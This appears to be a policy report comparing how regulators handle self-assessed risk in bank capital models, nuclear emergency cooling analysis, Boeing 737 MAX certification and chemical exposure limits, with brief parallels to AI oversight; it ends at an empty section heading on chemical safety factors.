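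A second desk-level test compares the risk model's daily profits and losses with those from the bank's pricing systems. It can expose a model that leaves out an important risk, even if markets have been calm and exceptions few. A bank also needs enough evidence of real transactions or firm quotes, for example 100 in a year, to include a price or rate in its model. Otherwise it has to hold capital based on a stress scenario.

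A trading desk that fails a test now moves to the standardised approach, while the rest of the bank's model stays in place. Supervisors can impose this more readily than a ban on the whole model, which would disrupt the bank's entire trading business.

### The case for keeping internal models

Banks reply that a uniform formula mismeasures many risks. If it gives every company without a credit rating the same weight, it makes loans to sound companies too expensive and loans to weak ones too attractive. A floor based on the formula brings back some of these distortions. A bank with an unusually safe mortgage book may have to hold capital against losses far larger than its borrowers have ever caused, and it may respond by selling its safest loans or leaving such lending to firms outside the rules.

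Basel I did encourage banks to take more risk within each category, and the German models ranked borrowers better than their critics might expect. US regulators now make a similar argument. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* reports that they want lower standard weights for mortgages and for company and consumer loans, partly to keep that lending from moving outside regulated banks. But they propose to do this by improving the standard formula. Mortgage weights would depend on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). That would make the formula more sensitive to risk without relying on a bank's own estimate of how likely borrowers are to default.

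The herding objection is harder to answer with a better formula. If every bank uses the same weights, every bank has a reason to buy assets whose weights are too low, so a mistake in the formula affects the whole system. Behn and colleagues cite Viral Acharya's argument that low weights on securities backed by home loans made them so popular with banks that they endangered the financial system. If banks used a variety of models, they might at least make different mistakes.

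That depends on the models' errors being independent. In Germany the errors seem to have been in the same direction, because every bank gained from a low estimate. Models can also create herding, because if they all respond to the same rise in market volatility, banks may all cut their positions in the same week. Plosser and Santos add that formal comparisons between banks could lead each one to report what it thinks the others believe. A supervisor who punishes outliers may therefore get estimates that are closer together but less informative.

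Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks applied to use internal ratings, because these required expensive systems and staff. To compensate banks for this expense, the regulation deliberately set capital requirements slightly lower on average under internal ratings. After the reform, these 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% compared with the others. The largest banks, whose failure would do the most harm, gained most from being allowed to measure their own risk. Some of the extra lending may have been good lending that the old rules discouraged, and Behn and colleagues do not try to weigh that benefit against the extra risk.

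### Implementation in late 2026

The United States is close to abandoning internal models for credit and operational risk. Under current rules, the largest banks calculate their capital requirements using both the standardised approach and their own models, and the stricter result applies. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* describes a March 2026 proposal that would abolish the model-based calculation and put the largest banks on a single, more detailed set of standard requirements.

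The same package would reduce the core capital requirements of the largest banks by 4.8% overall, according to ABA Banking Journal. Replacing a bank's own model with a standard formula therefore doesn't necessarily raise capital requirements, because the regulator still chooses how strict the formula is. The Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to seek comments on the package, with only Michael Barr opposed. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

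The European Union still allows internal models and has applied most of the 2017 standards since January 2025. Its output floor started at 50%, stands at 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, though some reliefs will last longer. The EU has postponed the new trading rules to January 2027. The United Kingdom plans to start applying the standards in January 2027, with a floor of 60% that rises to 72.5% in 2030. It plans to bring in the rules for internal trading models in January 2028.

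The differences are large for the bank whose standard formula gives 100 and whose own model gives 50. The table uses the same 100 for every country, although their standard formulas differ.

| Rule | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model with no floor | 50 | 4.0 |
| EU floor in 2026 | 55 | 4.4 |
| UK floor from January 2027 | 60 | 4.8 |
| Full Basel floor | 72.5 | 5.8 |
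| Present US rule for the largest banks | 100 | 8.0 |

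## Nuclear reactor cooling: prescribed assumptions or a realistic model with stated uncertainty

A bank that adopts its own risk model can end up with a lower capital requirement. The operator of an American nuclear reactor can also replace the regulator's calculation method with its own, but the reactor must still stay within the same safety limits.

The calculation concerns a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water faster than its ordinary pumps can replace it. The chain reaction stops within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. This heat starts at about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full output, or around 200 megawatts in a large reactor. The emergency core cooling system has to get water back into the core before the heat wrecks the fuel.

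The fuel sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction releases hydrogen and more heat, and turns the metal into brittle oxide. Brittle cladding may shatter when cold water reaches it, and broken fuel is harder to cool.

The US rule on emergency cooling, 10 CFR 50.46, dates from January 1974 and limits this damage. The rule's online text, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, caps the calculated cladding temperature at 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and oxidation at 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. Other limits cover hydrogen, the shape of the damaged core and long-term cooling. The operator must consider a range of pipe breaks, including one in which the largest pipe in the cooling system snaps and water pours out of both ends.

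These limits apply to calculated results, because nobody can break the main pipe of a working power station as a test. How well the 2,200°F limit protects the public therefore depends on how accurate the calculation is.

### Appendix K

Until 1988, operators had to base the calculation on the cautious assumptions listed in eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*. The appendix requires them to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, that radioactive decay produces 20% more heat than a 1971 industry standard predicts, and that the most damaging single failure of emergency equipment has happened. For some breaks, they must also treat the first emergency water to arrive as lost, because steam rushing out of the reactor may carry it away. If the water then rises through the core at less than an inch per second, they must count only the cooling that steam provides.

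Under Appendix K, the companies that designed reactors still wrote their own computer models. In 1974 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of experts that advises the regulator, believed that the four designers' models would conform to Appendix K once the designers had made further changes that the regulator's staff required.

*Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance*, a paper from the 1970s, explains that Appendix K was meant to give an upper bound on temperature and oxidation, but that there was no quantitative assessment of how cautious it was. Research over the following decade supplied one. In the Federal Register (1988), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that cladding in a real accident would be much cooler than Appendix K predicted. It argued that the exaggeration could harm safety, because engineers might design cooling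 systems and operating procedures for an accident that would not happen that way.

### The realistic alternative

Since October 1988, operators have been able to use a realistic (or "best-estimate") model instead. They must compare it with experiments, estimate its uncertainty and show a "high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits. The rule doesn't specify a figure, but the NRC's guide to this route, *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), accepts 95%, mainly because engineers already used that figure in similar work. The 95% applies once a pipe has broken, so it does not imply a 5% chance of an accident.

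| | Appendix K | Realistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from radioactive decay | 1.2 times a 1971 standard | Best estimate, with its uncertainty |
| Emergency equipment | Worst single failure | Single failure also assumed |
| Fit to experiments | Many equations must err on the cautious side | Should predict the average of the data |
| Allowance for doubt | Built into the assumptions | Calculated and added to the result |
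| To pass | The calculated result is within the limits | At least 95% probability of staying within them |

Suppose Appendix K gives 2,150°F for an invented plant, while a realistic model gives an average of 1,500°F with a standard deviation of 200°F. If the operator can justify a normal distribution, the guide lets it add two standard deviations, for a result of 1,900°F. The 95th percentile is about 1,830°F, and the extra 70°F allows for doubt about the shape of the distribution. The plant complies under either method, but the realistic model leaves 300°F of room below the limit instead of 50°F.

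An operator that doesn't need the extra room can keep using Appendix K indefinitely. It can also do so if a realistic calculation would give a less favourable answer. That is harmless only if Appendix K is the more cautious method.

### Experiments and review

A bank can check its model against each day's trading losses, but large pipe breaks are too rare to check a reactor model that way. Researchers had to stage accidents to get the evidence, and AI regulators have nothing comparable. The best-known tests took place at the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) facility in Idaho, a nuclear reactor of about 50 megawatts built so that researchers could deliberately drain its coolant. Between 1978 and 1985, they simulated pipe breaks of various sizes and recorded what happened to the fuel.

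In the first large-break tests, water cooled the fuel again within seconds, sooner than expected. Appendix K bars a model from assuming this early recovery. The tests used a real reactor, but some researchers suspected that the temperature sensors attached to the outside of the fuel rods had helped to cool them. The tests alone therefore could not settle whether fuel without those sensors would cool as early.

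LOFT was also much smaller than a commercial reactor. The NRC's guide therefore expects operators to compare their models with tests at several scales. If the comparison suggests that a model will underestimate the danger in a full-sized plant, operators have to improve it. Most other test facilities used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, so operators must account separately for uncertainty about the fuel. Operators also have to check quantities besides the peak temperature, because two errors can cancel out and still give the right temperature.

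The NRC and its contractors developed a procedure called code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU) for turning such comparisons into an estimate of overall uncertainty. Experts first choose a plant and an accident and rank the physical processes by how much they affect the result. They check that the computer code represents the important ones, then compare it with experiments of different sizes to see how its errors change with scale. They then assign a range to each important input, run the code across those ranges and combine the effects. A reviewer can follow each step and challenge specific decisions, such as treating a process as unimportant.

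This method was still largely untried when the NRC changed the rule. The ACRS and a second group of reviewers were generally favourable, but they noted that nobody had yet fully demonstrated it for small breaks or for the stage when water refills the core, and some doubted that anyone could. The NRC went ahead because operators did not have to use its method and would have to justify their own. Westinghouse and other companies introduced realistic methods for large breaks from the mid-1990s.

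The NRC also had its own computer codes. It wrote in the Federal Register that, in twenty years of experience, the most effective way to review a company's model had been independent analysis with independent methods. It expected to review only three or four general models, each taking about one staff-year, and then to do a short further check for each plant. German bank supervisors had a much harder job because they had far more models to check.

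### The 59-run argument

The 1989 guide did not require operators to state how confident they were in the 95% figure. Many later analyses do, using a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. The analyst runs the model 59 times, each time drawing a new random value for every uncertain input, such as the decay heat or the size of the break.

Suppose that fewer than 95% of all possible cases would stay under the limit. Each random run then has less than a 95% chance of staying under it, and the chance that all 59 do so is less than

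0.95^59 ≈ 0.049

If all 59 runs stay under the limit, the analyst can claim 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases would, because 1 − 0.95^59 is about 0.951. With 58 runs, the confidence is only 94.9%. Engineers call this a 95/95 result. The analyst doesn't need to know the shape of the distribution, and 59 runs are enough whether the model has five uncertain inputs or fifty. The same runs can cover all the numerical limits at once if a run counts as a success only when it meets every limit.

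Good plants often fail the test. If 99% of a plant's cases would stay under the limit, the chance that all 59 runs do so is only 55% (0.99^59). Planning 93 runs and allowing one failure gives the public the same assurance and raises that plant's chance of passing to 76%, but the analyst has to choose the plan before seeing any results. A plant exactly at the 95% mark has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-run test, but an operator that made five attempts with new random numbers would have a 22% chance of passing at least once.

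The argument covers only the uncertainty the analyst put into the model. If the model uses an equation that overstates how well steam cools the fuel, every run will predict fuel temperatures that are too low, and running it 59,000 times would not reveal the mistake. The same is true if the range for an input is too narrow or the model omits a physical process. Operators can also act in ways the model doesn't include. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut back the flow, and much of the core melted.

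Appendix K itself had listed the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a formula for heat transfer, as acceptable, but later research showed that it could overstate cooling. The NRC removed it from the list but let existing models keep it, because their other assumptions more than made up for the error. If changes to a model lower its calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more, the operator can no longer use the formula where it overstates cooling. This condition is sensible because it stops operators from removing much of the caution that offsets a known error while keeping the error.

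### The duty to report errors

Under 10 CFR 50.46, an operator whose model has been approved must still tell the NRC at least once a year about every change or error that affects the calculated temperature. If the effect is more than 50°F, the operator must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. If the corrected result breaks one of the limits, it must propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance.

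The rule adds the sizes of errors even when they go in opposite directions. If one mistake raised the result by 40°F and another lowered it by 30°F, the total is 70°F, not the net 10°F, and the operator has to report within 30 days. Companies asked the NRC to count only the net effect, to require reports only of errors that had made a plant look safer than it was, or to raise the reporting threshold to 100°F. The NRC refused all three, reasoning that a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model.

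Under a rule like this, JPMorgan's switch to a model that halved its measured risk would have drawn prompt attention, whether or not the new figure was right. The NRC admitted that its choice of 50°F was largely a matter of judgement. That threshold was also looser than the 20°F its staff had used before 1988.

A supplier of replacement fuel wanted to rely on other companies' earlier analyses, since new fuel doesn't change how water flows through the plant. The NRC accepted the technical point but refused, because shared responsibility would make it unclear who was accountable when somebody found an error. The EU's Code of Practice for AI is less strict, and lets a company compare its model with an earlier one instead of repeating some of the work.

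### Higher power and smaller margins

A lower calculated temperature is worth money because it lets the operator run the reactor at higher power. The NRC estimated in 1988 that a plant able to raise its power by 5% would save between $18 million and $127 million over time, in 1988 dollars. Other hardware would probably prevent increases above 5%. Plants that kept the same power could still save several million dollars a year on fuel and operations. They could also arrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons hit the reactor vessel, which would make its steel less likely to crack if cold water suddenly entered.

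Operators can also gain by replacing a single assumption within Appendix K. The 102% figure for power allows for measurement error, and an operator that proves its instruments are more accurate may use a lower one. The ACRS considered this change in *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* (2000), after hearing from NRC staff and Caldon, a company that made flow meters. If an operator shows that its error is at most 0.6%, it can raise the licensed power by about 1.4% (1.02 / 1.006) without changing the power assumed in the accident calculation. This substitution is especially easy to justify because the operator has removed a specific doubt by measuring power more accurately.

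Critics of the 1988 change thought the NRC was letting operators reduce safety margins. If the invented plant raises its power until the average calculated temperature goes from 1,500°F to 1,600°F, it still meets the limit, but a real accident would probably be hotter. Commissioner James Asselstine asked whether the NRC should prohibit power increases until it had resolved its other open safety questions. Another critic saw nothing wrong with large margins and called the rule illegal because its only justification was saving money.

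The NRC conceded that plants using the extra power would have less margin, but it considered the added risk negligible, partly because a large pipe break is very unlikely. It argued that safety factors exist to cover uncertainty and should shrink as uncertainty does. That argument is good when researchers have measured the uncertainty, but a large margin also protects against mistakes nobody has found yet, as it did with the faulty heat-transfer formula. Although the experiments justified giving up some of the margin, they could not show how much of it covered unknown errors.

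### The fixed limits and the rule in 2026

The rule still includes both routes, and its online text of July 2026 shows no amendment since 2007. But fixed limits protect people only if they are right. The NRC proposed revising them in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), after research had found new ways in which cladding can become brittle. For example, cladding absorbs hydrogen during normal use, so old fuel may become dangerously brittle before it reaches 17% oxidation. Frepoli, Yurko and colleagues (2016) also describe how NRC-sponsored experiments called the existing criteria into question.

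The NRC produced a preliminary draft of a final rule, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements And Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, but the old limits remain. An operator could run an excellent model 59 times and meet the limits every time without learning whether the cladding would survive, because the model only predicts how hot and oxidised the cladding will get.

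In 2022, Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with caps on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1% in a small break and 10% in a large one. According to the NRC's notice, he pointed out that German reactors must already meet those caps. The NRC (2025) denied the petition.

In July 2026, after a presidential order to overhaul its regulations, the NRC made a much broader proposal. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators make some changes to their methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking their own models and quantifying uncertainty. The effect may be smaller for cooling than for other areas, because the cooling rule has its own requirements for models and for reporting changes to them.

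Another part of the proposal would let operators suggest alternatives to existing acceptance criteria, provided they kept adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection. If the NRC allowed this for the 2,200°F limit, an operator could replace the threshold as well as the test. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) broadly supports the proposal but warns that removing prescriptive requirements could introduce new safety weaknesses. The committee was also concerned that making such broad changes so quickly might lead to contradictions between them.

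The NRC would rely more on operators' own checks while losing some of the people who can judge those checks. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff losses and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. In November, the NRC narrowed the role of the ACRS, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). An operator can still state its model's uncertainty to the nearest degree, but the NRC needs people who can run an independent model to check whether that figure is believable.

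## Aircraft certification: the manufacturer rates the hazard

The operator of a nuclear reactor must show that the plant stays within limits set by the regulator. The manufacturer of an airliner also rates how harmful each possible failure would be. That rating determines how reliable the equipment must be and how carefully engineers must develop and check it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can reject a rating, but it does not start from the worst rating and require the manufacturer to justify a lower one. Boeing's rating of one software function on its 737 MAX proved too low. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

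### Four classes of failure

Manufacturers of large aircraft sort failures into four classes, each with a usual limit on how often the failure may happen.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduced control or backup equipment, or a clearly higher workload | 1 in 100,000 |
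| Hazardous | A large loss of control or safety margin, perhaps with a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could have a given major failure about 30 times a year and still meet the limit. The same fleet could have a given catastrophic failure only about once in 333 years.

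A higher class also requires more work on the software. Under the industry's standard, if a software failure would be major, tests must run every statement in the program. If the failure would be hazardous, tests must also take every decision in the program both ways. If it would be catastrophic, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome. People who did not write the code must also do more of the checking as the class rises.

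The hazard class can determine how many sensors a system needs. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 flight-hours. One sensor is reliable enough if the resulting failure is rated major, but a hundred times too unreliable if it is rated hazardous. If the system acts only when two independent sensors agree, both would have to be wrong in the same hour to cause the failure, and the chance of that is about one in 10 billion. If the failure is rated catastrophic, the system cannot depend on one sensor, however reliable, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

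### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

A manufacturer submits its ratings as part of a much larger body of evidence that the aircraft meets the FAA's rules. US law lets the FAA delegate checking that evidence to qualified private individuals. At a large manufacturer, most of them are company employees working in an FAA-authorised unit. They decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design complies with the rules, while the company pays their salaries. House investigators called this "conflicted representation", according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

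After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), says that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had only 45, of whom 24 were engineers. Those engineers had to make some findings themselves and oversee Boeing's, across five families of aircraft.

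The FAA initially let Boeing accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance, and later delegated more. The reviewers had not seen other companies routinely receive this power. They also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. These employees had to try to resolve difficult questions within their unit before involving the FAA's experts.

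Delegation and hazard rating are separate arrangements. Boeing would have rated the hazards even if the FAA had made every finding itself. Delegation affected who was likely to notice a bad rating.

### MCAS gets more authority

Boeing designed the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing partly countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

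MCAS was first designed to work only in tight, high-speed turns that airline pilots rarely fly. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as a minor hazard, since the aircraft would handle a little worse without it. Boeing rated a false activation during normal flight as major.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reviewed that rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had reasoned that pilots would easily notice the movement, could hold the nose up with the control column or reverse the movement with a switch, and, if it continued, would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser.

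Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as hazardous when it happened outside normal flight, at speeds and angles that an airliner seldom reaches. The limit for a hazardous failure was one in 10 million flight hours, and Boeing counted the rarity of those conditions towards it. Boeing put the chance of being in them at one in 1,000, so MCAS itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴). That was ten times as often as the less severe rating, major, allowed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this a non-standard use of the one-in-1,000 figure, which it thought the FAA meant for choosing which test flights to make.

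In March 2016, Boeing decided that the MAX also needed MCAS at low speed, where flight tests had shown that the aircraft handled poorly as it approached a stall. The tail has less effect at low speed, so Boeing let MCAS shift it by up to 2.5 degrees in each movement, about four times the original limit. MCAS still relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

Boeing reassessed part of this change. According to the NTSB, pilots tried the stronger version in a motion simulator, and Boeing concluded that the hazard class was still right. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its formal safety assessment after revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high-speed flight. Revision D added low-speed flight, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing thought an update was unnecessary because it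 regarded high speed as the critical case.

Boeing had also analysed combinations of failures. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. It already classed that case as catastrophic, so it didn't revise the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis did not cover a false reading from one sensor alone, which was a milder failure before MCAS but became much worse with it. By considering only the worst case, which seems cautious, Boeing missed a failure that was more likely and, with MCAS, could also destroy the aircraft.

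### Four seconds

The "major" rating depended on pilots responding quickly. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react, and Boeing used these four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a false activation would move it by 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees before the pilot stopped it. Boeing thought a pilot could easily handle that.

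Under the original limit, this assumption hardly mattered for a single activation, because MCAS would have stopped at 0.6 degrees even if the pilot did nothing. The new limit made safety depend on the pilot's reaction time, which nobody had properly tested. MCAS would move the stabilizer about one degree if the pilot reacted in four seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the four-second figure. The three-second part dates to at least the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming. The reviewers cited a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

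The fault was easier to recognise in Boeing's simulator tests than in the accidents. The testers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the broken sensor that might have caused the movement. In the accidents, the sensor's false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how so many warnings at once would affect the pilots.

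On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the first false activation lasted nine seconds. The captain began to counter it about 12 seconds after it started and reversed only part of the movement. If the false reading persisted, MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch. Boeing had assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one because the crew would fully correct each of them. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS activated more than 20 times over six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations.

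Some evidence supports Boeing's view that pilots could handle the fault. A different Lion Air crew had the same problem on the aircraft's previous flight, switched off the electric trim that MCAS used, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched it off too, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. They then had to turn a wheel by hand, which takes more force at high speed, and the recorder data suggest that they turned the electric trim back on shortly before the crash. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force on that wheel, so pilots practising in it could not have discovered the difficulty. Only one of the three crews handled the fault successfully, which is not enough to justify a major rating.

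### What reached the FAA

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA had some knowledge of MCAS. But Boeing had scattered the information across many documents and given it to groups that were not in contact with each other. The certification plans did not describe the extension of MCAS to low speed. The FAA received a summary of the hazard ratings too late to influence the design, and the important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files. The FAA had at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review but later delegated the review to Boeing's unit.

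Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The reviewers thought the differences were important enough that Boeing should have pointed them out. They believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

The FAA group that decides how much training pilots need knew even less. In January 2016, the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that it need not consider the cumulative effect of the differences between the MAX and the previous 737. The FAA had worried that the differences together might require more than Level B training, which pilots can complete without a simulator. Early that year, around the time of the low-speed revision, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft flight crew manual, so pilots who were supposed to react within four seconds did not know that the function existed.

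The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA first responded with an order that gave pilots more detail about the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The order still relied on pilots to contain the fault, and the second crash followed four months later.

### A presumption that Boeing rebutted

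Hazard ratings have no cautious default, but the FAA's Changed Product Rule does. It requires a new version of an old aircraft to meet the latest safety rules in the areas that the changes affect, unless the manufacturer shows that an exception applies, for example because the latest rule would add little safety or would be impractical.

Boeing obtained exceptions from about 40 regulations. One concerned the cockpit alert system, which Boeing wanted to keep similar to the previous model's to avoid confusing pilots who moved between them. The safety argument was reasonable, but it assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the older aircraft. Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered the assumption unwarranted.

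The rule also had a gap that better evidence would not have closed. It covered only changed parts and parts affected by a change. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as before, and MCAS did not affect them. But they affected MCAS, so a faulty sensor could cause MCAS to bring down the aircraft. The reviewers wanted the FAA to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise.

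They nevertheless found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure treated this as the most damning fact. They argued that the regulatory system is flawed if an aircraft can comply with the regulations and crash twice in five months. They blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions and a lack of transparency, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight".

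### The case for delegation

The FAA could not easily take over the work of 1,500 Boeing specialists, because the engineers who know how an aircraft's software works are the ones who wrote it. The agency would have to recruit people with the same knowledge, many of them presumably from Boeing, and they would gradually lose touch with the designs. Most aviation authorities delegate for this reason, and the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) notes that Congress had encouraged the FAA to do so.

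The safety record under delegation is also very good. In the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In more than ten years, one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and accident investigators contributed to that record too, so we can't tell from it how much delegation helped. But with a record this good, it is hard to argue that delegation is reckless in itself.

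The reviewers similarly wrote that the extent of delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved. They also asked whether Boeing's unit had too many procedures that kept its staff from talking to the FAA. Their view seems right for the many findings that apply a settled method to a familiar part. It is less convincing for a hazard rating that depends on a disputed assumption about people, because expertise in the product doesn't tell an engineer how a frightened pilot will react. Anthropic's proposal for AI would also leave the first assessment to the developer, but an outside evaluator would review the developer's reasoning.

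### The 2020 Act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act kept delegation but changed what the FAA must know before delegating. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It must also explain how the system can fail and keep all of this information up to date.

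The Act also restricts delegation for critical design features, those whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate a compliance finding or the review of a safety assessment for such a feature until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour, which addresses the four-second problem. But if the FAA relies on the manufacturer's rating to decide which features are critical, the check does not apply to a feature wrongly rated as major. The rule might have covered MCAS, but only because Boeing rated one of its failures as hazardous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had recommended examining every major hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response, which would close this gap.

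Other provisions protect the employees who act for the FAA. The agency must approve their appointment, managers may not interfere with their work, and they may talk to FAA staff directly. In 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had made retaliation harder but could still punish these employees through decisions about pay and who is laid off first. The Act also requires large manufacturers to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks across the company.

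The NTSB had asked for tested methods of predicting how pilots respond to a failure and the many alerts it may set off. Pilots' responses can be difficult to measure when the manufacturer is involved. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the independent team that the agency appointed to evaluate the redesigned MCAS. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced separate FAA simulator tests, which were supposed to check the failed assumption about how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

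In August 2024, the FAA added requirements for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures to its main system safety rule, though manufacturers still propose the severity rating for each failure. A working group had recommended updating the rule more than twenty years earlier.

### Delegation in 2025 and 2026

Boeing still has its delegated authority, which the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025. The FAA had also taken back a narrower job, the final certification of each new aircraft before delivery, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing start issuing these certificates again, in alternate weeks with the FAA. The FAA can therefore compare Boeing's inspections directly with its own, although a badly fitted part on a finished aircraft is much easier to find than a wrong assumption in a design.

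*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported the inspector general's view that much work remained after the FAA's first reforms. Two of the 14 recommendations from the inspector general's audit were still open in June 2026, according to the Department of Transportation OIG. One concerns the FAA group that assesses how pilots will use an aircraft. That group had not fully understood MCAS. The other recommendation is for the FAA to update the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology in old designs.

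## Chemical exposure limits: default safety factors and data that replace them

Toxicologists have had a cautious default for chemicals since 1954, whereas the FAA has none for hazard ratings. That year, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that people should eat no more than a hundredth of the dose that left laboratory animals unharmed. Regulators still divide that dose by 100 when they know little else about a chemical. Companies, officials and campaigners have argued for decades about when evidence is good enough to justify a different number.

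### From an animal test to a safe dose

Toxicologists give groups of animals different daily doses of a chemical and look for harm. The highest dose at which they find none is the no-effect dose. A regulator divides it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others:

safe dose = no-effect dose / (10 × 10)

A no-effect dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day (mg/kg) therefore gives a limit of 0.5 mg/kg, or 35 milligrams a day for an adult who weighs 70 kilograms. The main international guidance on replacing these factors, *Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors for Interspecies Differences and Human Variability* (2005) from the World Health Organization (WHO), describes the factor of 100 as common practice, not necessarily the ideal value. The method is for harms that have a threshold, a dose below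 which the chance of harm is negligible. For chemicals that directly damage genes, toxicologists generally assume that any dose carries some risk.

A study with too few animals can miss harm and so raise the no-effect dose. If a dose harms 10% of animals, a test on ten has a 35% chance of showing no harm (0.9^10), while a test on fifty has a 0.5% chance. Regulators can avoid this problem by fitting a curve to all the results and starting from a cautious estimate of the dose that harms, say, 5% of the animals. With this method, a small study tends to give a lower starting dose because it leaves more uncertainty, so the company has a reason to test more animals.

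### Replacing part of a factor

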